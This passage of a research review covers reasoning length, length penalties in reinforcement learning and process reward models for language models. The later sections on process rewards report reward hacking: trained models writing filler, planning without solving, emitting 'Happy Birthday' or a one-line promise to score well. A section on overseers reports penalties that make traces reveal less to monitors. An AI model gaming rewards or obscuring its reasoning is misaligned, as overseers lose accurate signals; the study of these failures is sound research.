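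The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the task. In the conversations about exceptions, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and on GPQA much of the work is reasoning from knowledge the model may already have. In both cases, more reasoning can improve the answer and bring confidence closer to accuracy. But it won't produce a date that the model can't recall.

Zhao and colleagues state this limit formally. Let I be the information that the trained model holds about the answer to a question with m equally likely answers. However long the model reasons without outside help, its chance of error is at least

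$$1 - \frac{I + \ln 2}{\ln m}$$

For the birthday of someone the model knows nothing about, I is 0 and m is 365, so the model must be wrong at least 88% of the time. The bound is loose, since a blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time. The team also tested GPT-5 mini on questions about hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

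This explains why accuracy stays flat, but not why confidence rises. A model that knows nothing about a birthday could still be perfectly calibrated by stating a confidence of 1 in 365, or by declining to answer. On TriviaQA, the reasoning models became better calibrated with almost no gain in accuracy, so reasoning can help a model recognize that it doesn't know an answer even when it can't help the model find it.

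Whether confidence rises or falls may depend on what the extra text contains. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, removing alternatives and changes of direction from the reasoning made the model overconfident. In the trace about the AI association, gpt-oss-20b filled the extra length with invented support for one date. A model with partial knowledge may have real alternatives to consider, while one with almost none has to make up whatever it adds. That would also fit the worse calibration on SimpleQA, but nobody has yet tested it by varying one model's reasoning budget on questions sorted by that model's knowledge of them.

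Several of these studies make longer reasoning look worse by examining only wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues looked for confirmation bias in traces that ended in errors. That sample excludes any trace in which a model moved from "maybe" to "fairly sure" about a correct date, so researchers can't use it to measure how often growing confidence is misplaced. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting right answers, wrong answers and refusals together, which would avoid this problem if researchers did so for every question at every budget. The newest model in any of these comparisons of reasoning budgets is GPT-5, from August 2025, so we don't yet know how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

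## Penalties on the length of reasoning

An outcome reward ignores length, so the obvious way to discourage needlessly long traces is to add a length penalty, a term that lowers the reward as the trace gets longer. Models quickly shorten their traces in response, but they often cut necessary reasoning too.

### Why traces grow during training

The GRPO formula given earlier treats each answer as a unit. In practice the algorithm works token by token, and its original version divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. That comes to about −0.0012 per token in a wrong answer of 500 tokens, and about −0.00012 in one of 5,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as strongly, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, the division favors short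 ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). It removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation in the advantage. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with each algorithm. Traces lengthened under both while the reward was rising, but only under GRPO did they keep lengthening after the reward had nearly leveled off. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were also much shorter under Dr. GRPO. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from removing the division by length.

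Liu and colleagues found the same bias in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, where every text has the same fixed length, so dividing by that length doesn't introduce a bias.

Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong answers roughly balance each other in GRPO, and that the bias is stronger in a related algorithm, GSPO, where right answers come to dominate and responses shrink. However, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 base model with GRPO's averaging and found that its wrong answers were much longer than its right ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer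 outputs than training on right ones alone, which is consistent with wrong answers causing the growth.

Traces also lengthen where GRPO exerts no direct pressure. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, tracked questions that a model already answered correctly in every sample, so every advantage was zero. Its traces on these questions still grew, and during reinforcement learning words such as "however" and "wait" became more frequent on both easy and hard questions. They argue that because one network handles both kinds of question, habits that help on hard ones carry over to easy ones. Imitation training also lengthened the traces, which GRPO's bias can't explain. But in the reinforcement learning runs, the habits that carried over may have come partly from that bias.

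### Four kinds of penalty

Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let ℓ be the length in tokens. Simple versions of the main reward designs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Linear:}\quad & r = c - \gamma\,\ell \\
\text{Target length:}\quad & r = c - \gamma\,|\ell - \ell^{*}| \\
\text{Group comparison:}\quad & r = c + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}\right) \\
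\text{Near the limit:}\quad & r = c - \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\ell - \ell_0}{L - \ell_0}\right)\right)
\end{aligned}$$

With γ = 0.0001 and λ = 1, the linear penalty subtracts 0.4 from the reward for a correct 4,000-token answer, leaving 0.6.

With a target ℓ* of 3,000 tokens, the reward is 0.9. An answer of 2,000 tokens would get the same reward, because this version also penalizes answers that are too short. L1 (2025), the best-known method of this type, states the desired length in the prompt so that users can choose it after training. One variant trains the model to match that length, and another trains it only to stay below it.

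Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, was trained with a length penalty that compares each answer with the shortest and longest answers sampled for the same question. If those have 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens gets a reward of 1.25, which is 1 for being correct plus 0.25 for being shorter than the midpoint of 6,000. Because the comparison is made separately for each question, 4,000 tokens can count as short on a hard problem and long on an easy one.

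The last design does not penalize most answers. If the limit L is 16,000 tokens and the penalty begins at 12,000, the example answer keeps its full reward of 1. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, includes this kind of penalty.

### Learning to fail quickly

A linear length penalty on every answer favors shorter wrong answers on questions the model can't solve. Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 per token and a group has two wrong answers, of 500 and 6,000 tokens. Their rewards are −0.05 and −0.6, with a mean of −0.325, so their advantages are +0.275 and −0.275 before any division by the standard deviation. Training therefore makes the 500-token answer more probable only because it is shorter.

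Adding a correct answer to the group doesn't always help. If the correct answer takes 6,000 tokens, it gets a reward of 0.4, and the short incorrect answer still has an advantage of +0.03.

Applying the length penalty only to right answers removes this signal, because both failures then get a reward of 0. Their advantages are zero if the group has no right answer, and both are −0.13 when the right answer is included.

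*Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, was trained with a heavy penalty of 0.005 per token on every answer. In 50 training steps, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 53.9% to 35.6%, while its average response shrank from 78 to 29 tokens. The average reward implied by these figures still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because each token saved was worth half a percentage point of accuracy. The model's responses were short to begin with, so the result shows the danger of a badly chosen penalty more than the harm of shortening long traces.

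A smaller penalty isn't necessarily safe, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the group of two wrong answers, this makes the advantages +1 and −1, and they would be the same with a penalty a thousand times weaker. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-1.7B in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. The runs below all gave right answers the same bonus for brevity and differed only in the weight of the length term on wrong answers. Accuracy is on MATH-500 after 1,200 steps.

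| Weight on wrong answers | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0 (first run) | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0 (second run) | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs that applied a length term to wrong answers collapsed, but so did one of the two runs that didn't. With so few runs, this is weak evidence that applying the term to wrong answers caused the collapses. The paper's printed reward formula also contradicts its theory. The formula gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, while the theory assumes a lower one. If the team used the printed formula, the theory can't explain why the traces became so short.

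When every answer in a group is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation makes trivial differences in length count as much as large ones. Lee and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that advantages grow without limit as the lengths become similar. The same division keeps any advantage in a group of 16 from exceeding √15, or about 3.9.

The ACOER method gives a bonus for brevity only to correct answers. It measures brevity against a moving average of the lengths of recent correct answers, and reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. On MATH-500, it cut tokens by 62% with about the same accuracy as the original model.

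### Separating length from correctness

Penalties on right answers alone can still punish good work. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, worked out the effect of a linear penalty when wrong answers get 0. If n of G answers are right, with average length L̄, the advantage of a right answer before division by the standard deviation is

$$A_i = \left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(\ell_i - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar{L}\right)$$

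The formula compares the length of each right answer with the average length of right answers multiplied by n/G, the fraction of answers that are right. If 4 of 16 answers are right and average 4,000 tokens, the comparison length is only 1,000. With γ = 0.0001, a right answer of 12,000 tokens gets 0.75 − 0.0001 × (12,000 − 1,000) = −0.35, so training makes it less probable even though it solved a problem that most attempts failed.

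Part of this complaint doesn't apply to standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any reduction that is the same for every right answer. For example, rewards of 0.6 and 0 lead to the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. But unusually long right answers are still at a disadvantage.

Peng and colleagues' method, DDCA, computes two advantages. The first depends only on correctness. The second compares the length of each right answer with the lengths of the other right answers. DDCA multiplies the second by the share of answers that are right, then subtracts it from the first. If 4 of 16 answers to a question are right, the length advantage is multiplied by a quarter. Each right answer then gets +0.8 for correctness and loses at most 0.25 times a chosen weight for length, so at ordinary weights its advantage stays positive however long it is.

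The team trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models and averaged the results over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | R1-distilled Qwen: accuracy | Tokens | DeepScaleR: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 6,612 | 72.5% | 4,522 |
| No length term | 68.1% | 6,061 | 72.5% | 4,182 |
| Linear penalty | 64.6% | 4,747 | 68.3% | 2,981 |
| Separate length signal (DDCA) | 68.5% | 4,908 | 72.2% | 3,095 |

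Separating the signals raised accuracy by about four points at nearly equal length. The linear penalty did the most damage on GSM8K, the easiest set, where DeepScaleR's traces shrank from 1,700 to 224 tokens and its accuracy fell by almost ten points. This doesn't fully fit Peng and colleagues' argument that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard questions and too lenient on easy ones.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) separates brevity and correctness differently, making brevity the objective and correctness a constraint. On GSM8K, its method was more accurate than one that combined the two signals. At 7 billion parameters, the combined method had cut answers to 127 tokens but reduced accuracy.

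### Stronger penalties and harder problems

In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of two length penalties, one that uses a fixed bound, as in DAPO, and one that compares responses within a group, as in Kimi k1.5. Stronger penalties shortened traces faster but lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length. The table gives averages over seven sets of mathematics problems.

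| Training | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Tokens | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 9,250 | 68.4% | 8,809 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.6% | 5,998 | 69.5% | 5,689 |
| Fixed bound | 67.6% | 4,311 | 66.3% | 4,712 |
| Group comparison | 64.4% | 3,967 | 60.3% | 2,993 |
| Extra weight on the shortest right answer | 71.7% | 5,133 | 71.3% | 4,716 |

GRPO shortened the traces by about 35% without any length penalty. These models had already learned to reason at great length, so their traces had more room to shrink than those of the base models in Liu and colleagues' experiment. A cap on answer length during training can also shorten traces, because a trace that hits the cap receives no reward. Either way, comparing a penalized model only with the original one attributes to the penalty savings that further training would have produced anyway.

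The last row shows the team's own method, which leaves the reward unchanged and gives extra weight to the shortest correct answer in each group. Qwen3-4B trained this way produced outputs of almost exactly the same length as with the fixed-bound penalty, and was five points more accurate.

The idea came from the observation that, within a group, shorter answers were at first more often right. This advantage faded as the penalties took effect. Wang and colleagues treat the initial correlation as proof of overthinking, but it could also arise because traces run longer once they have gone wrong. The comparison at equal length doesn't depend on Wang and colleagues' interpretation.

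Target lengths have similar drawbacks. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two L1 variants with the 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Both variants used about 61% fewer tokens and averaged 59.0% on five benchmarks, compared with 64.2% for the distilled model. They scored about one point lower on MATH-500 and eight to nine points lower on AIME 2024.

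### Aiming at redundant text

All the penalties so far treat a trace as a block, so the step that solves the problem costs as much per token as the fourth repetition of a sum. Li and colleagues' own method, SWAP, divides the penalty unequally. It splits a trace into steps of about 350 tokens and measures, after each one, how much the step raised the log-probability of the correct answer. Call this gain g_k for step k. A right answer longer than the median right answer in its group, ℓ_med, receives a total penalty P, and each step's share of it, w_k, shrinks as the gain grows:

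$$P = \lambda\,\frac{\ell - \ell_{\mathrm{med}}}{\ell_{\mathrm{med}}}, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-g_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-g_j/\tau}}$$

If the median is 4,000 tokens and a trace has 6,000, P is 0.5 at λ = 1. If that trace has three steps, with gains of 2, 0 and 0, then at τ = 1 the first step gets a penalty of 0.03 and each of the others gets 0.23. The method also rewards steps directly for their gains.

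| Training of the 1.5B distilled model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Penalty shared equally among steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Penalty weighted by gain (SWAP) | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Training with a weighted penalty used a quarter fewer tokens than sharing the penalty equally, with the same average accuracy. It used 39% fewer tokens than training without a penalty, with slightly higher accuracy. The weighted penalty raised accuracy by 5.7 points over the original model, and training without a penalty raised it by 4.8.

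The measure of usefulness can miss steps that check a correct result or rule out a tempting wrong approach. Such steps may not make the right answer more probable, in which case they receive the full penalty. On AIME 2025, the version with the weighted penalty scored 23.3% and the version with the equal penalty scored 25.4%, though a difference this small on 30 problems may be due to chance.

*APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) penalizes only the text after the final answer first appears. Such text made up nearly 45% of the reasoning traces of four models. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the first complete answer matched the final one in 95.8% of cases, so later checks rarely changed the answer. The share of text after the answer was similar in wrong traces (42.5%) and right ones (39.8%), so a high share did not indicate that the model had solved the problem.

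These figures are compatible with the high rates of harmful overthinking found by cutting reasoning traces short and forcing an answer. A forced answer can come before the model has written any answer of its own, when the answer it would give may still change.

Chang and colleagues report that the penalty roughly halved the length of two models' reasoning traces while accuracy rose, but the comparison is with the original models, so it also includes the effect of further training. The trade-off is clearest in the remaining 4% of cases, where some changes of answer are corrections that a model trained to stop at its first answer would not make.

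DOT, a method from Wu and colleagues, intervenes even less often. Only when all the answers to a question are right does it cut off traces longer than the group's mean length plus three standard deviations. Suppose 31 answers have 2,000 tokens each and one has 10,000. The cutoff is about 6,400 tokens, so the long trace loses its final answer and gets no reward. Its advantage is then −5.6, while each of the others gets +0.18.

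The method altered only about 0.5% of responses, yet a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 67% fewer tokens on AIME 2024, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 52.2%. Training also capped answers at 8,000 tokens, which encourages brevity by itself. A stricter cap of 4,000 tokens lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72.4% to 65.3%, so larger models can't necessarily cut more text without losing accuracy.

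Even these rare cuts quickly made the model's choices almost deterministic at words that open a new line of reasoning. The team had to add a separate penalty on abrupt changes to preserve some variety.

### Brevity and discipline

Length penalties directly train models to stop when more thought adds nothing, which is one of the four habits of epistemic discipline. The better designs succeed at this, at least for small and medium-sized models on mathematics. The main results of these studies cover accuracy and length, but not calibration, resistance to irrelevant details, or whether the conclusion depends on the reasoning, so good scores are not evidence of improvement in those three areas.

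Training models to reason more briefly may harm their calibration. *ExpThink* (2026), another method for shortening traces, reduced words such as "But", "Wait" and "Not sure" by 78.8% while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. The number of steps fell by 63%, so these words became about 43% less common per step. The paper concludes that the model lost unnecessary hedging. However, Yoon and colleagues found that editing alternatives and changes of direction out of a model's traces made the model far more overconfident, even though its accuracy stayed intact. This result may not apply to trained models, which might learn to weigh alternatives without writing them down. Asking the same model for its confidence before and after brevity training would show whether the training makes it overconfident.

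The effect of a length penalty depends on which text it removes. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared traces that followed the same plan and differed only in how fully they spelled it out. For reasoning models, the extra length made almost no difference to accuracy on MATH-500. When the longer versions did do better, they more often contained steps that verified a result or tested it by substitution. Removing wordy phrasing therefore seems safe, but removing checks may not be, and a per-token penalty applies equally to both.

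The effect of a length penalty on the other failures is harder to predict. A shorter trace leaves less room for irrelevant details, but Gema and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets helped as often as they hurt. The penalty also lowers the reward for loops, although a loop that never reaches an answer already gets no reward. It could make motivated reasoning worse, because the shortest argument for a favored conclusion leaves out the objections.

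### What overseers can learn from short traces

People and monitoring programs read traces to learn why a model gave an answer. A short trace takes less effort to read. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy traces hinder weaker models acting as overseers and burden human readers. But an easily read trace can still omit the reason for the answer.

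A July 2026 paper tested for such omissions by training Qwen3 models of 4 and 14 billion parameters with length penalties of several strengths, then giving them hints that could bias their answers. It also trained a control with the same rewards but no length penalty, to separate the effect of brevity from that of reinforcement learning in general. According to NeuronFeed's news summary, *Length penalties in AI reasoning models reduce transparency*, the models kept most of their accuracy but revealed much less about what had influenced their answers, on all five sets of questions. The design is sound, but a secondhand summary is a weak basis for judging the size of the effect.

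Penalties can also change the language of a trace. In *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, models had to track a series of coin flips under a length penalty that conflicted with the task, and they began to use abbreviations that readers could no longer decode with certainty. The paper distinguishes such penalties from ones that are compatible with the task, so the damage may depend on whether the model needs the text that the penalty discourages.

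OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring works better when models think longer. This result is about how long a model reasons when it is used, so it doesn't show that training for brevity makes a model harder to monitor. Because of it, though, developers who shorten reasoning traces should measure what monitors can still detect, as well as how many answers remain correct.

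## Rewards for individual reasoning steps

Length penalties change how much a model writes, but credit for correctness still depends on the final answer. In the earlier counting example, the trace with two miscounts that cancel earns the full reward, and the trace that only forgets a subtraction earns nothing. A process reward scores each step, so it can penalize the miscounts in the first trace and credit the correct steps in the second. These scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a second language model trained to rate each step of a trace.

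### Splitting, labeling and scoring

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built the best-known early PRM in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They first trained a model to put each step on its own line, so that a program could split its solutions at the line breaks. People then labeled steps as positive if they were correct and made progress, neutral if they were correct but made none, and negative if they were wrong or unreasonable. For most of the data, labelers stopped at the first negative step. They would have stopped at "34 multiples of 3" in the lucky trace, while the trace that ends in 53 would have kept the credit for its correct counts.

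The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. The PRM predicts a label after the last token of each step in a solution, and training raises the probability it assigns to the labeler's choice. The trained PRM can then estimate in a single pass the probability that each step of a new solution is correct.

Developers can use these scores to rank finished answers, having a model write many solutions and keeping the one that scores best. They can also use the scores as rewards during training, so that the model learns to write steps that score well. Lightman and colleagues tested only ranking. When their generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, the PRM's top choice was right 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from newer exams, with 100 solutions each, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained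 only on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

Those two scorers were trained on different solutions, so the team also trained smaller ones on identical data, which the large PRM labeled in place of humans. Scorers trained on step labels did better than those trained on final-answer labels at every dataset size, probably because the label "wrong answer" doesn't show where a long solution failed.

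### Labels from repeated completions

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with sampling. The method cuts a solution after each step, has a model complete it N times, and compares the N final answers with the known one. Each step's hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer.

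Suppose a trace opens by miscounting 34 multiples of 3, and one of eight completions still reaches the right answer because a second error cancels the first. The soft label for the miscount is 0.125, but the hard label is 1. More completions make this problem worse. If a wrong step still leads to the right answer in 10% of completions, its hard label is wrong 34% of the time with four completions and 57% with eight.

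Math-Shepherd labeled 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels based on four completions from a 70-billion-parameter model were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell with more completions. The paper's training data used hard labels based on eight completions from a much smaller model, so those labels may have been less than 86% accurate.

A deeper problem is that a completion label measures whether a model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is valid. If a problem is very hard, a correct step gets a bad label when the model can't finish the solution. The model can also repair a wrong step and reach the answer, which gives that step a good label. Von Recum and colleagues found that most reasoning models recover from an inserted error nearly every time, so stronger models could produce less informative labels.

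The method still worked in training. Step rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, while rewards from a learned scorer of whole answers raised it to 81.8%. On competition problems, step rewards raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.0%, and whole-answer rewards raised it to 31.3%. Both kinds of reward came from learned scorers, so these results don't show that step rewards beat a program that checks the answer.

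After training, ranking the model's answers with the process reward model (PRM) also no longer beat majority voting on MATH-500. PRM ranking led by 37.3% to 35.1% before training but trailed by 41.1% to 42.3% afterwards.

### Step rewards from final answers alone

A third approach needs neither labelers nor completions. The scorer is a copy of the language model, π_φ, which training gradually moves away from a fixed reference copy, π_ref. Its score for an answer y is

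$$r(y) = \beta \sum_{t} \ln \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where β is a constant and y_t is the token at position t. Training pushes the total up for right answers and down for wrong ones, using the logistic function to turn it into a predicted chance of being right. Because the total is a sum over tokens, each step's share of it can serve as that step's reward. If three steps contribute 1.2, −0.2 and 1.0, the total is 2.0 and the predicted chance is 88%. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) found that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to this kind of training brought no further improvement.

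PRIME, introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025), uses these scores in reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME samples several answers per question in each round, checks them against the answer key, and drops the questions where all or none are right. It then updates the scorer on the remaining answers and combines the scorer's step rewards with the outcome reward. Frequent updates can correct the scorer when the model finds a way to exploit it.

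PRIME improved on its starting model by an average of 15.1% across several benchmarks, but that figure includes any gain the outcome reward would have produced alone. The step scores are also less informative than they seem. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits only the total score for a whole answer, while the method uses the scores of individual steps. Step scores of 3, −2 and 1 would have fitted the answer above equally well, but would have marked the second step as a serious error.

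### Why DeepSeek left step rewards out of R1

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to label, since automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. It also expected a process reward model to lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek agreed that process reward models are good at ranking answers, but considered their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation.

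### Paying for filler

Some reward hacking occurs because standard reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that follow each step, so a model can increase its total reward by writing more steps. The table compares four ways to combine step scores.

| Response | Sum | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Ten steps at 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
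| Four steps at 0.9 and a wrong one at 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| The same with five filler steps at 0.9 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, adding five filler steps doubles the reward of a sound solution, and a padded wrong solution scores higher than a short correct one. Averaging the scores removes the direct reward for length, but filler still dilutes the error and raises the wrong solution's score from 0.74 to 0.82. Filler doesn't affect the minimum score. Multiplying the scores lowers the reward with every extra step, including useful ones.

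Lightman and colleagues found that ranking solutions by the product of their step scores worked about as well as ranking them by the minimum. The product picked a right answer 78.2% of the time and the minimum 77.6%. Both figures come from counting neutral steps as positive, so correct filler scored as well as real progress. This does little harm when the solutions already exist, but a model in training can learn to produce any amount of filler.

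Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the sum and the minimum in training. To get the minimum, they reweighted the step scores r₁ to r_n before the usual addition:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 and the paper's setting of T = 0.1, the lowest-scoring step keeps almost its whole score, and the other two keep about 0.0003 each. Every step up to and including the worst one then gets credit of about 0.1, and any later step gets almost nothing.

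When step scores were summed, training collapsed after 25 training steps. The model learned to plan without ever starting on the problem, apparently because the sum rewarded planning and penalized attempts at a solution. In one example, the process reward model (PRM) scored three planning steps well and several flawed solution steps badly. Math-Shepherd avoided this collapse with ordinary PPO, perhaps because it capped text at 512 tokens and penalized distance from the original model much more heavily.

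Training with the minimum stayed stable for much longer. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Outcome reward | 48.3% |
| PRIME | 48.9% |
| Step rewards, minimum | 49.3% |
| Step rewards, minimum, with answer keys for 10% of problems | 53.3% |

The clearest advantage of step rewards here is that they matched the outcome reward's accuracy with about 30% as many training steps. The combination's lead in the last row is less secure, because nearly all of it comes from one contest with 40 problems. Without that contest, the combination is less than a point ahead of step rewards alone, but it stays about 2.5 points ahead for the two other models that Cheng and colleagues trained.

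Even with the minimum, every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed, in one case at around step 270. The model began to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The PRM scores each step from the text before it, with no information about whether a solution will follow, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error. Adding answer keys for a tenth of the problems prevented these failures.

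Small design choices created other loopholes. When the team subtracted the group's average step reward at every step, responses with more steps had more reward subtracted, so the model put its whole solution into one very long step. In a run with doubled step rewards, a few long, repetitive responses reached the right answer and got full credit, and training collapsed within five updates. The PRM's training data contained no such repetition, so the PRM did not give these responses low scores.

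*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also warns that step feedback can produce overly long reasoning unless something constrains the whole response. (Length penalties that fall mainly on unhelpful steps are one such constraint.)

Researchers at large companies, including Meta AI and Google DeepMind, have continued to work on the problem. With colleagues from both, Wu, Zhu and others (2026) wrote *rePIRL*, which learns step rewards by contrasting expert traces with a model's own wrong answers and averages the rewards to limit hacking. Its experiments used models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how either company trains its main models. *VeriGate* (2026) still considers it problematic to use process reward model scores naively as the main reward.

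### Style and logic

A scorer that responds to how reasoning looks would reward a model for imitating the appearance of good reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (March 2026) tested two open 7-billion-parameter PRMs for this problem, one from Qwen and one from Skywork. They edited existing solutions and measured the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
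|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

The first two changes keep the logic intact, and both PRMs rightly ignored them. Among the changes that break the logic, Qwen's scores fell sharply for changed numbers and false assumptions, while Skywork's barely moved for false assumptions. It is unclear which PRM is better at detecting an unrelated question, because these averages contradict the paper's text, which says that Skywork reliably penalizes the mismatch and Qwen mostly misses it.

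Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning, though their table supports this much better for Skywork than for Qwen. More worrying are the results when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with PRM scores as the only reward. With a small Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model wrote one sentence promising to solve the problem and stopped. The Qwen reward was the minimum score over steps, which doesn't penalize missing steps, so this is the same failure as the birthday greetings.

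The team rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, to see how much of the Skywork gain came from style. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model. Style accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Accuracy hardly rose, so the remaining 57% may come from features that rephrasing preserves, such as elaborate but flawed arguments, rather than from better reasoning.

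Rephrasing barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions but lowered the scores of the trained model's solutions by 0.17. A PRM can therefore pass a test on existing text and still favor features that a model learns to exploit during training. The choice of problems made this outcome more likely, because the model could solve almost none of them and so had few correct solutions to learn from. Cheng and colleagues used easier problems and saw real gains before the hacking began.

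Checking steps with a program is one way to avoid a scorer's bias toward certain styles. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a process reward model (PRM) brings back the opacity and vulnerability to gaming that answer checks had removed. It instead uses a program to test whether each step's output has the required form, which works only where someone can specify that form.

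### Right answers by guess-and-check

A solution can also contain no false step and still fail to establish its answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues studied this in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026), using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They looked for solutions that replace the essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula from memory, generalizing from a few cases, or proposing an answer and checking it against only some of the conditions.

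Three models voted on whether each solution did this. They flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems, and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. Among answers graded correct on the two harder groups, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the older GPT-4.1. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

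An outcome reward gives all these answers full credit. Ren and colleagues point out that step scores may do the same, because each check of a guessed candidate can be correct. The flaw is that the steps don't rule out other candidates, and detecting it requires judging the whole solution.

That judgment is difficult even for Ren and colleagues. In their main worked example, a model must find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root, tests the primes near 200,162 and multiplies them until the product matches. The researchers count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory, but a number has only one factorization into primes, so the matching product proves the answer. Some of the flagged solutions are therefore valid, though unexpected.

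The voting models agreed with human experts on 75.4% of a sample of 300 solutions. They missed 39% of the shortcuts experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because of the missed shortcuts. But at these error rates, misses outnumber false alarms only if more than about 30% of solutions contain shortcuts. For the best models, the true share of solutions with shortcuts could be lower than reported.

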